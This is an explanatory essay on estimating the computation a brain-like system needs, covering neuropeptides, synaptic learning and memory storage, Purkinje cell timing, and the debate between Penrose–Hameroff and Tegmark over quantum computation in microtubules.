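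The highest totals also depend on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is not sensitive to small-scale details. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom, but they can't take this kind of shortcut with turbulent fluids. A model of a neuron might replace the positions of individual molecules with concentrations, or the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its strength. The figure of 10^43 FLOP/s is relevant only if every such shortcut fails.

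Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation. The consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and the metabolome, at 10^25. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought early emulations might need some detail about protein complexes, but expected mature ones not to need most of it. John Fiala, who proposed the scale of levels, thought fully capturing ion channels and second messengers would probably require modelling at least the metabolome. Carlsmith warned that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. The participants were also considering how to copy a particular person's brain, a stricter goal than matching what human brains can do.

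Upinder Bhalla, who builds computer models of neurons' chemical networks, gives a much lower figure. His *Molecular computation in neurons* (2014) describes an "enormous and largely hidden layer of molecular computation", but according to Carlsmith, the paper estimates only about 10^6 computations per second per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, that is 100 computations per second per synapse.

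A chemical computation is not necessarily one FLOP. If each took 10 FLOP to reproduce, the total would be 10^18 FLOP/s. Bhalla's figure is therefore at or just above the top of the standard estimate, but it would still greatly raise the estimate of someone who, like Carlsmith, thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. Bhalla considers molecular computation important, so the figure is better evidence than a count of proteins.

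### Neuropeptides

Neurons also release chemicals that act well beyond the synapse. Neuropeptides, such as oxytocin and the endorphins, are small protein-like molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and mostly act through slow receptors like the one for noradrenaline. Carlsmith gave four reasons to expect that non-synaptic signals would add little computation. Compared with synaptic signals, each type is slower, less precisely targeted, no more common, or less clearly relevant to the tasks a brain performs, and most have more than one of these limitations.

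The last reason doesn't apply to neuropeptides, since Carlsmith himself thought there was strong evidence that such chemicals affect what brains do. The argument that they add only a little computation has to rest on how often, how fast and how precisely they act.

Neuropeptide release is rare. Leng and Ludwig (2008), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that a nerve terminal may fire about 400 times before it releases a single vesicle, the small package that holds the peptide. At the brain's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a terminal would release one vesicle about every seven minutes to every hour. Even if every synapse released neuropeptides this way, which is surely an exaggeration, there would be one release for every 400 synaptic events. A model could therefore use 400 FLOP on each release and add only 1 FLOP per synaptic event.

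The figure of 400 spikes comes from terminals in the pituitary gland that release hormones into the blood, and terminals elsewhere in the brain may behave differently. But there is reason to expect release to be rare in general, because a vesicle of neuropeptide may hold more than ten times as many messenger molecules as an ordinary one, and neurons have no known way to recover and reuse the molecules.

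Neuropeptides may last for minutes after release and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away. Leng and Ludwig compare them to "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. A model can represent this kind of signal as the peptide's concentration in a brain region instead of a separate message to each cell.

To estimate the computation for neuropeptide signalling in the whole brain, we can divide its 1.4 litres into 1.4 × 10^12 cubes, each 0.01 mm across. (The roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute gives a million times as many cubes of this size, but its own formula produces the lower number.) Tracking 100 neuropeptides in every cube, ten times a second and at 10 FLOP per update, would take about 10^16 FLOP/s. Letting every neuron respond to all 100 local concentrations would add 10^15 FLOP/s. Cubes 0.1 mm across might be small enough for signals that travel as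 far as neuropeptides do, and would reduce the computation for tracking by a factor of 1,000.

### Slow signals that interact with fast ones

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone says it is hard to rule out that molecular signalling processes are so numerous, with so many possible states and such complex interactions, that they require a lot of computation despite being slow. He mentions research by Stephen Smith and colleagues, who found signs of dozens of distinct neuropeptide networks in the cortex.

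Marblestone's point is logically correct, but the interactions would have to be very complex to change the estimate much. Suppose each neuron responds to 100 neuropeptides and each one alters the effect of every other, giving about 10^4 pairs per neuron. At 10 FLOP per pair, ten times a second, the total for the whole brain would be 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still within the standard range. If every combination of three also had its own effect, the total would be about 10^19 FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that neurons depend on so many separate combinations, and most neurons probably lack receptors for many of the peptides.

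Fast and slow processes in neurons interact, but Eve Marder told Open Philanthropy that neuroscientists sometimes act as if a wall separated short-term, medium-term and long-term changes, partly because of the limits of their experiments and simulations. If this interaction meant a computer had to recalculate every slow variable whenever a fast one changed, the amount of computation could grow considerably. With 100 slow variables in each neuron, updates every millisecond and 10 FLOP per update, it would come to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

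A slow variable doesn't usually need more frequent updates just because it interacts with a fast one. When a slow variable affects a fast one, the fast calculation can use the slow variable's latest stored value, which will barely have changed. When a spike affects a slow variable, the computer can add the effect as the spike occurs. More frequent updates matter only when the slow variable itself changes quickly.

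Some chemical signals act faster than people usually assume. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with light and recorded which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from those predicted from the worm's wiring diagram. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing the vesicles that carry neuropeptides, some responses disappeared, including ones that normally began in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection.

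This is direct evidence that signals outside synapses can trigger activity in particular neurons as well as change an animal's general state. It weakens the claims that these signals are slow and imprecise, at least in a small animal whose neurons are close together. It may also help explain why researchers who knew the worm's wiring couldn't reproduce its behaviour.

But this signalling does little to raise an estimate of the brain's compute. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 ordered pairs. Suppose every pair had its own chemical connection, and a computer updated each connection every millisecond, using 10 FLOP per update. The total would be about 10^9 FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of what one V100 GPU can do.

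### Importance to behaviour and computational cost

Most of Thagard's evidence is about how much chemistry matters to thought. Caffeine makes people more alert by blocking adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleep. Prozac prolongs the action of serotonin, and alcohol interferes with glutamate receptors that are important for learning. These examples are good evidence for Thagard's conclusion that human thinking depends on the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical activity.

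The effects of drugs on mood and attention don't support a high estimate of the computation involved in molecular signalling. A drug that spreads through the bloodstream cannot carry a separate message to each neuron. If it changes mood or attention, a coarse signal must be enough to produce a large change in behaviour, and a coarse signal takes little computation to model. Anthony Zador similarly told Open Philanthropy that global signals might be very important to how a model works without adding much to its computational burden. Thagard did not think that every model of the mind had to include molecules. He compared models to maps, which need more detail for hiking in the Alps than for showing that Italy is south of Switzerland.

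Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, provide another example. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are not working, then cause the fish to change its behaviour. This function is important, but it needs little computation, because keeping a running total takes only one addition for each new piece of evidence.

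Thagard believed the brain had 10 to 50 times as many glia as neurons, but more recent counts put the ratio at about one to one. At that ratio, if glia needed as much computation per cell as neurons do, they would only double the total. Astrocytes might need more per cell, because one human astrocyte may contact about two million synapses. But if an astrocyte only has to register each synaptic event, that adds perhaps 1 FLOP per event, which would double the low end of the standard estimate and hardly affect the high end.

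Electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell to another, might require more computation than their number suggests. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, and neuroscientists generally consider them less important. Chris Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that one way to model an electrical synapse is as a connection that updates at every time step instead of only when a spike occurs. With one-millisecond steps, one such synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. If only one synapse in a thousand were electrical, the electrical synapses would need about as many updates as all the chemical ones combined.

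## Molecular machinery for learning and memory

Modelers can treat many of the brain's chemical signals as slow adjustments to a few settings in each neuron. Learning is harder to simplify because it can adjust each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses separately. An AI developer can train a network, freeze its weights and then run it, but a brain keeps changing its synapses while it uses them. Carlsmith therefore estimated the computation for learning separately. Tying a shoelace takes almost no learning once someone knows how, but brains also learn new skills, so a system that matches them must do so too.

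The slowest changes add little to the compute needed. Zuo and colleagues (2005), whom Carlsmith cites, found that adult mice lose and regrow 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks. In a human brain, replacing 4% of synapses in that time would mean about 3 million to 30 million replacements per second. Even if each took a million FLOP to simulate, the total would be 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, around the bottom of the standard range. Changes in the strength of existing synapses could take much more compute, depending on how often a model has to update them.

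### How much a synapse stores

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated a synapse's storage capacity from the sizes of spines in the rat hippocampus. Larger spines generally have stronger synapses. In electron microscope images, the researchers found pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same spikes and belonged to the same cell, so any difference in size would show how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

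They found 17 usable pairs in three rats. The heads of paired spines were nearly identical in volume, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 39%. Spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60 overall. The researchers counted two sizes as distinct if an observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which makes each distinct size about 17% larger than the one below it:

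Number of sizes = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

A synapse that can be any of 26 sizes can store log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. Bartol and colleagues consider this a minimum, because measurement errors may have made the pairs look less alike than they were. According to Neuroscience News, researchers previously thought these synapses could store only one or two bits. The new estimate raises the number of sizes about tenfold, but the number of bits only two- to fivefold.

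Storage capacity probably varies between synapses. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) reports differences between parts of the hippocampus. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that capacity in one of these parts grew after long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength that researchers can produce with bursts of stimulation.

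Counting sizes also shows only how much a synapse could store, not how much the brain can retrieve from it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction and notes that a synapse's location also stores information. If a new synapse could form in any of 1,000 places, its location would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as its strength. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) instead calculates how much single connections, pairs and larger groups reveal about the patterns a network has learned.

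The precision of spine sizes suggests that lasting changes happen slowly. A synapse may release neurotransmitter for only 10% of the spikes that reach it. Bartol and colleagues calculated that such a synapse would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size this precisely, while one that responds to half its spikes would need about 145. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, this averaging takes between two and a half minutes and three and a half hours. A model might still have to add each spike to a running total, but that takes only about one FLOP per synaptic event.

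### Benna and Fusi's model of a synapse

The size of a spine reflects the synapse's current strength. A synapse may also have hidden variables, such as the states of its enzymes, that affect how its strength will change later. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015; journal version 2016) explains why these would be useful. Synapses that change easily soon lose old memories as new ones overwrite them, while synapses that resist change keep old memories but store new ones only weakly.

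Memory models from the 1980s avoided this problem because they set no limits on how strong or weak a synapse could become. With these limits, the number of memories that N easily changed synapses could hold grew only with the logarithm of N. More rigid synapses could hold a number proportional to √N, but each memory contained little information.

Benna and Fusi compare a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes some. Liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels even out:

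C_k × du_k/dt = g_(k−1) × (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k × (u_(k+1) − u_k)

Here u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is the beaker's cross-sectional area, and g_(k−1) and g_k are the sizes of the tubes on either side. Each beaker has twice the area of the one before it, and each tube is half the size of the previous tube, so the level changes about four times more slowly from one beaker to the next. A new memory quickly changes the level in the first beaker, and the change gradually spreads to the slower ones. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers help restore older memories that recent changes have disturbed.

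This design makes memories fade more slowly. With N synapses, a new memory's signal starts out roughly √N times as strong as the noise from other memories. In the best earlier models, the signal is proportional to 1/t after the brain has stored t more memories, so it falls to the level of the noise after about √N of them. In the beaker model, the signal is proportional to 1/√t and stays above the noise for almost N memories. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate the improvement at a factor of almost 10^7.

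Few beakers are needed, because each additional one makes memories last about four times as long. If the brain stores one memory a minute, a rate Benna and Fusi chose only as an illustration, the slowest of twelve beakers changes over about 2^25 minutes, or 64 years.

The model shows that hidden variables would be useful, but not that real synapses work this way. It assumes that memories are random and unrelated and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Its memory also gets much worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) suggests that the slow variables could be spread over different neurons or brain areas, rather than held inside each synapse, with memories passed on by replaying patterns of activity. In that case, the standard estimate would already include much of the computation, because it counts signals between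 neurons.

Carlsmith guessed that running a model with such synapses would take 2 to 30 times as many FLOP as running one with a single variable per synapse, though he called this range very uncertain. In one test he cites, Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial network, and the running time rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. Running time is a poor measure of FLOP, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect a small increase. If a computer updates each beaker a quarter as often as the one before, all the beakers together need less than 4/3 as many updates as the first beaker alone (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on).

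The same model needs much more memory. The table compares a synapse that has only a strength, as measured by Bartol and colleagues, with a version Benna and Fusi simulated, which has twelve variables of 35 levels each.

| Synapse model | Bits per synapse | Memory for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | Relative number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable with 26 levels | 4.7 | 59 to 590 terabytes | 1 |
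| Twelve variables with 35 levels each | 62 | 770 to 7,700 terabytes | 1.33 |

The stored information grows thirteenfold, but the updates increase by only a third. Processing an incoming spike takes no extra computation, because only the first variable affects the neuron's voltage. Finding that synapses store much more than 4.7 bits would therefore be strong evidence that a brain-like system needs more memory, but only weak evidence that it needs more FLOP/s.

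### The cost of learning rules

A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and sometimes also a reward or error signal. Carlsmith estimated that each update takes 3 to 5 FLOP, enough to multiply a few numbers together and add the result to the synapse's weight.

Developers train most AI systems with gradient methods, which calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so learning this way roughly doubles the total computation.

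The table adds these figures to a base of 1 FLOP per synaptic event and assumes one Hebbian update per event.

| Learning model | Cost | FLOP/s for signalling and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 2 times a static network | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 |
| Hebbian rule | 3 to 5 FLOP per update | 4 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^15 |
| Benna and Fusi's synapse | 2 to 30 times a one-variable synapse | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^16 |

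Some learning rules, such as second-order methods, would take far more computation because they also calculate how the effects of changing one weight depend on the others. With 10^14 synapses there are about 10^28 ordered pairs, so even one FLOP per pair would require an impossible amount of computation. Paul Christiano considered it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, and Adam Marblestone had not seen any proposal for how it could.

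In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist, favoured the view that the brain learns by a method that scales like backpropagation. He pointed out that people learn, from fairly little data, many tasks that evolution could not have prepared them for. He thought it reasonable to allow ten times as much computation for learning as for signalling. Barak Pearlmutter told Open Philanthropy that learning would probably double the computation, and mentioned work in which the increase was sixfold at worst. Anthony Zador doubted that the brain uses backpropagation, and thought evolution had wired in much of what matters for intelligence. He expected synaptic changes to take only a small number of FLOP per synaptic event.

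These experts agree that learning takes little computation, even though they disagree about how the brain learns. But they base all their figures on learning rules that people already understand. Eric Jonas told Open Philanthropy that the theories of learning in computer science miss the interesting properties of natural systems, and that the computation needed for learning is even harder to estimate than the computation that determines when neurons fire.

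### Tuning ion channels

Konrad Kording proposed a higher estimate because he thinks the brain tunes its ion channels as well as its synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he argues that a synapse needs a signal about how it affects the neuron's firing in order to change in a useful direction. If the cell can provide that signal to a synapse, it can provide the same kind of signal to an ion channel without using extra resources. Kording therefore expects evolution to have used both.

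The argument is plausible, and neurons do change their channels with experience. But Kording acknowledged that current techniques are very bad at measuring these changes. The existence of a useful signal also doesn't prove that cells use it to tune channels in each part of a dendrite separately.

Neurons have many more ion channels than synapses, but a model can store the density of each channel type in each compartment of the cell instead of tuning every channel. With 1,000 compartments and 12 channel types, a neuron has 12,000 densities, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. Updating every density once a second at 5 FLOP per update would take 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is within the standard range.

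Tuned channels would raise the estimate much more if a model also had to simulate their activity from moment to moment. These channels determine how synapses on the same branch affect one another, so learning could make each neuron's dendrites behave differently. Kording's high estimate of 10^20 multiplications per second allows for this, but the compact networks that imitate a rat neuron suggest that simulating dendrites takes far less computation.

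### Learned timing in a single cell

The best evidence for memory inside a single cell comes from experiments on blinking. If a tone repeatedly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control this blink. They normally fire steadily, which inhibits the cells they connect to. After training, they pause at the right time, which triggers the blink.

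In the usual explanation, other cells track the time. *Flow of Time* describes one version, in which the tone sets off a changing pattern of activity among the cerebellum's many granule cells. Each moment after the tone has its own pattern, so a Purkinje cell can learn to respond to the pattern that comes just before the puff.

Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested whether a Purkinje cell needs such a pattern. In ferrets, they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the parallel fibres (the granule cells' axons), which contained no information about when to respond. After a fixed delay, they stimulated the climbing fibre, which normally signals the puff. The Purkinje cells still learned pauses that matched the delay, even when drugs blocked the nearby inhibitory cells that might have shaped the response.

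*Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* (2016) describes a later experiment in which Johansson and colleagues disrupted the learned timing by blocking a receptor called mGluR7. This gave a clue to the mechanism. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (2021), Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues modelled how reactions involving this receptor could store an interval. Such models show that this kind of storage is chemically possible, but they don't identify the molecule that stores the time.

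The experiment is good evidence that a Purkinje cell can learn an interval without a timed pattern of input. It is weaker evidence that the cell does all the timing during ordinary learning, when granule cells might also provide useful patterns. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (2020) describes the mechanism as debated.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel has used these results to argue that memory is molecular. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), which he wrote with Johansson and others, argues that the brain must store facts such as durations in a form that later computations can use, and that researchers should therefore look for a physical structure that encodes a measurable amount of information, as computer memory does. The Purkinje cell's pause is a promising place to look because, according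 to the paper, no other learned change in a single cell matches the measured properties of learned behaviour. But finding that one kind of cell stores intervals doesn't show that most neurons store facts in molecules.

Learned timing would in any case take little computation to model. Storing an interval of up to one second to the nearest 10 milliseconds takes about 7 bits. When a signal arrives, a computer can calculate when the pause should begin and end. If this took 10 FLOP and happened for every synaptic event in the brain, the total would be 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Timing inside the cell might reduce the computation needed to model the brain, since the model would not need a large population of granule cells to track time.

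### RNA transfer in sea slugs

A more radical proposal is that long-term memories are stored in the cell's nucleus. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen et al., 2018) tested this in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The researchers gave animals electric shocks to the tail on two consecutive days, which made them withdraw their siphon, a fleshy tube, more strongly in response to a light touch. They then extracted RNA from the trained animals' nervous systems and injected it into untrained animals.

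A day later, the recipients also had a stronger withdrawal reflex, while animals that received RNA from untrained donors did not. The effect depended on DNA methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes a cell uses. In tests on cells in a dish, RNA from trained animals made sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) calls this the strongest challenge so far to the view that synapses store memories. But the shocks only made a reflex more sensitive and did not teach the animals to connect one event with another. The injected RNA could have had the same effect by making sensory neurons generally more excitable, without carrying any details of what had happened to the donor. The title of Carney's (2018) commentary on the experiment is suitably cautious, calling the result a "memory-like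 behavioral effect".

Other experiments suggest that changes in synaptic strength may not fully explain memory. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (2023) cites work on *Aplysia* and on the mammalian hippocampus in which some long-term memories survived the loss of those changes. These memories could be stored inside cells, but they could also be stored in the pattern of connections between them.

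Jonas said that molecular storage would change estimates of the brain's compute by several orders of magnitude. It could do that for memory. If each of 10^11 neurons stored a million bits in its nucleus, the total would be about 12,500 terabytes, at least 20 times as much as the synaptic strengths in the table above. But FLOP/s depend on how often the brain uses or changes those bits, and biologists consider gene activity fast if it responds within minutes. If every neuron processed its whole store once a minute, at one FLOP per bit, this would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Jonas's claim would hold for FLOP/s only if neurons searched or recombined large parts of the store many times a second.

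### Updating every synapse each millisecond

Learning could raise the estimate well above the standard range if every synapse needs frequent updates whether or not a spike arrives. Kording thought most of the brain's computation might come from updating itself every second, or even every couple of milliseconds. The table shows how the estimate depends on update frequency if each update takes 5 FLOP.

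| When a model updates synapses | FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|
| Once an hour | 10^11 to 10^12 |
| Whenever the neuron on either side fires | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Every millisecond for 100 milliseconds after a spike arrives | 5 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^17 |
| Every millisecond | 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18 |
| Every millisecond, with twelve variables per synapse | 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^19 |

Precise timing alone doesn't require constant updates. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse typically strengthens if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after, so a shift of a few milliseconds can reverse the change. But an event-based model can calculate the change at the next spike.

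This shortcut may fail when learning depends on the voltage or calcium in a dendritic branch, which can keep changing after a spike. Even then, a model could update just the active synapses. That would take at most 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about five times the top of the standard estimate.

The two highest rows apply only if idle synapses keep changing in important ways that no simple formula can predict. Carlsmith considered learning one of his largest uncertainties, but his best guess was 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. Richards said that very complex interactions could occur in the dense cluster of proteins on the receiving side of a synapse, possibly adding many orders of magnitude to the estimate. Researchers can't yet track the states of those proteins well enough to find out. Experiments have shown that disturbing the proteins alters how synapses change, but Richards pointed out that this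 would also happen if their main function were to keep a single synaptic weight stable.

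## Proposed quantum computation in microtubules

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, propose that protein tubes inside neurons, called microtubules, carry out quantum computations, and that conscious experience occurs when these computations end. They believe that models describing the chemistry of learning with concentrations and reaction rates miss something essential about neurons. They estimate that microtubules could perform 10^16 operations per second in each neuron, which would raise the brain compute estimate far more than dendrites or synapses are likely to.

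### Superposition and decoherence

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, such as two locations. Each alternative has an amplitude, a number that determines how likely a measurement is to produce that result. Amplitudes behave like waves and can reinforce or cancel each other, so being in a superposition is different from being in one unknown location. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and use cancellation to make wrong answers unlikely.

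Amplitudes cancel reliably only while their waves stay in step. Decoherence is the loss of this synchrony through contact with the surroundings. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a tiny grain in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain bounces off differently depending on where the grain is, so the water now holds a record of its location. This ends the superposition for all practical purposes, even though the collision barely moves the grain. Large objects therefore lose their superpositions long before friction slows them down.

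### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, usually built from 13 parallel columns of a protein called tubulin. They help cells keep their shape, separate the chromosomes when a cell divides, and serve as tracks along which motor proteins carry supplies to distant synapses. Neurons don't divide, so their microtubules can stay in place much longer than those of other cells.

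Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's theorem, which concerns sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that are powerful enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, there is a true statement that it cannot prove. A mathematician who knows that the system is consistent can still see that the statement is true. Penrose concludes that human understanding does not come from following any such system, so no computer program can reproduce it.

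The argument has a well-known gap. To recognise the unprovable statement as true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. A system that described all of the mathematician's own reasoning would be very complicated, and the mathematician might be unable to tell whether it was consistent. People also make mistakes, so their reasoning might not be consistent.

If thought really is non-computable, ordinary quantum computation can't explain it, because a conventional computer can calculate whatever a quantum computer does, although it may need vastly more operations. Penrose therefore turned to a part of physics that remains unsettled: how a superposition becomes the single outcome that people observe. In standard quantum mechanics, the outcome is random. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, propose that gravity causes this collapse, and that in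 the brain a non-computable process influences which outcome occurs. The alternatives in a superposition put mass in slightly different places, and the greater the difference, the sooner the superposition collapses:

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here τ is the average time until collapse, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A single isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years. Hameroff and Penrose calculate that a superposition of 20 billion tubulins, or 0.1% of those in 20,000 neurons, would collapse after about 25 milliseconds. This is the period of a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that they associate with consciousness. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In the theory, each organised collapse is a moment of experience and selects tubulin states that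 influence whether neurons fire.

The theory's claims about consciousness, computing power and non-computability could be true or false independently of one another. If collapse produces consciousness but doesn't affect the signals neurons send, a computer could match the brain's performance without reproducing collapse. If microtubules do a great deal of computation that affects those signals, the brain compute estimate might have to rise. If thought is non-computable, no number of FLOP/s would be enough for tasks that depend on it.

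Some supporters separate these claims. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) argues that consciousness depends on a quantum process in the brain, but treats the argument from Gödel's theorem and the role of gravity as separate proposals. Hameroff and Penrose themselves suggest that microtubules throughout biology may do useful quantum computation without producing conscious moments.

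### Counting operations in microtubules

Hameroff and Penrose get their figure of 10^16 operations per second per neuron by multiplying 10^9 tubulins, each storing one bit, by 10^7 switches per second. They note that a conventional estimate gives the same number for the whole brain. That estimate assumes 100 signals per second at each synapse, which is at least 100 times the likely average.

Counting each tubulin switch as an operation gives 10^27 operations per second for 10^11 neurons. If a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce each switch, this is ten billion times the top of the standard estimate and a million times the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was more than 90% likely to be enough. The total depends on how many tubulins take part and how fast they switch. Hameroff and Penrose expect only a fraction of tubulins to be involved in consciousness, and they cite electrical resonances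 in microtubules at thousands as well as millions of cycles per second.

| Tubulins taking part | Switches per second | Operations per second in one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 10^7 | 10^13 | 10^24 |
| All 10^9 | 10^3 | 10^12 | 10^23 |
| 0.1% | 10^3 | 10^9 | 10^20 |

None of these figures requires quantum effects. Hameroff and others had earlier proposed that microtubules compute classically, with each tubulin's state depending on its neighbours' states. Hameroff and Penrose added quantum mechanics because they thought extra computing power alone couldn't explain consciousness.

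The count has the same weakness as Thagard's count of protein molecules, because it measures how many changes could occur rather than how many affect the signals a neuron sends. If a neuron fires once a second, its tubulin would switch states 10^16 times for every spike. Those switches could be steps in a long computation with a short output, but the count isn't evidence that they are.

Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules could affect firing by shifting the voltage at which a neuron fires. They cite recordings from cortical neurons in which this threshold varied from spike to spike. But ion channels can also produce such variation, since recent changes in voltage affect how many sodium channels are ready to open. They also suggest that tubulin states direct motor proteins to particular synapses. That could matter for learning, but the proteins carry cargo far too slowly for a model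 to need ten million updates a second.

### How long a superposition could last in a neuron

Quantum computation in microtubules would require superpositions that last long enough to be useful. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would disappear almost immediately. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) replied that he had analysed the wrong model, and they calculated much longer lifetimes.

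| Calculation or requirement | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark: a neuron both firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Tegmark: an electrical disturbance in a microtubule | 10^-13 |
| Hagan and colleagues: revised calculation | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Hagan and colleagues: microtubules surrounded by gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Needed for 40 conscious moments per second in the original theory | 0.025 |
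| Needed in a newer version of the theory | about 10^-8 |

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have these ions on both sides at once, and collisions with water and other ions would reveal which side the sodium ions were on. Hagan and colleagues agree that such superpositions are unlikely, and say that Orch OR doesn't use them.

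For microtubules, Tegmark used this formula:

τ ≈ 4πε₀ × a³ × √(mkT) / (N × q² × s)

The time τ depends on the distance *a* to the nearest ion outside the superposition, that ion's mass *m* and the temperature *T*. *N* is the number of unit charges in the superposition, *q* is the size of one unit charge, and *s* is the distance between the two locations. The other symbols are physical constants. Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance that travels along the microtubule and carries about 940 unit charges. He assumed that its two locations were at least 24 nanometres apart, which is the width of the tube. The disturbance would take about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to travel along a short microtubule, millions of times longer than its superposition would last.

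Hagan and colleagues objected that Orch OR involves different states of the tubulin protein, in which atomic nuclei shift by only a few millionths of a nanometre. That makes *s* about ten million times smaller and τ longer by the same factor. They lengthened τ further by treating tubulin as an electric dipole (a molecule with separated positive and negative charge) instead of a net charge, and by allowing for how water weakens electric forces. They also suggested that a gel of the protein actin might keep disruptive ions about ten times further away, which would make τ about 1,000 times longer.

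Hagan and colleagues' revised calculation still doesn't support the theory. In the 2014 version of the theory, the nuclei shift because electrons move by about a nanometre, and surrounding ions also respond to the electrons' charge. For one electron and a separation of one nanometre, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of only about 10^-9 seconds, even with Hagan and colleagues' values for distance and the effect of water.

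The other reason is that Hagan and colleagues used the dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory needs 20 billion tubulins in one superposition. If the surroundings disturb each tubulin independently, the whole superposition will last about one 20-billionth as long as a single tubulin's, or under 10^-14 seconds on Hagan and colleagues' revised figures.

They also criticised Tegmark's formula because it implies that superpositions last longer as temperature rises, contrary to experience. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) argues that they misjudged the range of temperatures to which the formula applies. Tegmark had assumed that the positions of surrounding ions were as certain as quantum mechanics allows, which lengthens the estimated lifetime of superpositions. The formula therefore gives a generous estimate at body temperature and shouldn't be read as a general rule for how decoherence varies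 with temperature.

Hameroff and Penrose later proposed a version that relies on beats, the slower rhythms that two oscillations produce at the difference between their frequencies. For example, oscillations at 10 million and 10,000,040 cycles per second produce 40 beats per second. A superposition might then need to last for much less time, about 10^-8 seconds, but it would have to include about a billion neurons for gravity to collapse it that quickly. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition with more charges also decoheres faster, so shortening the required time this way doesn't obviously solve the problem.

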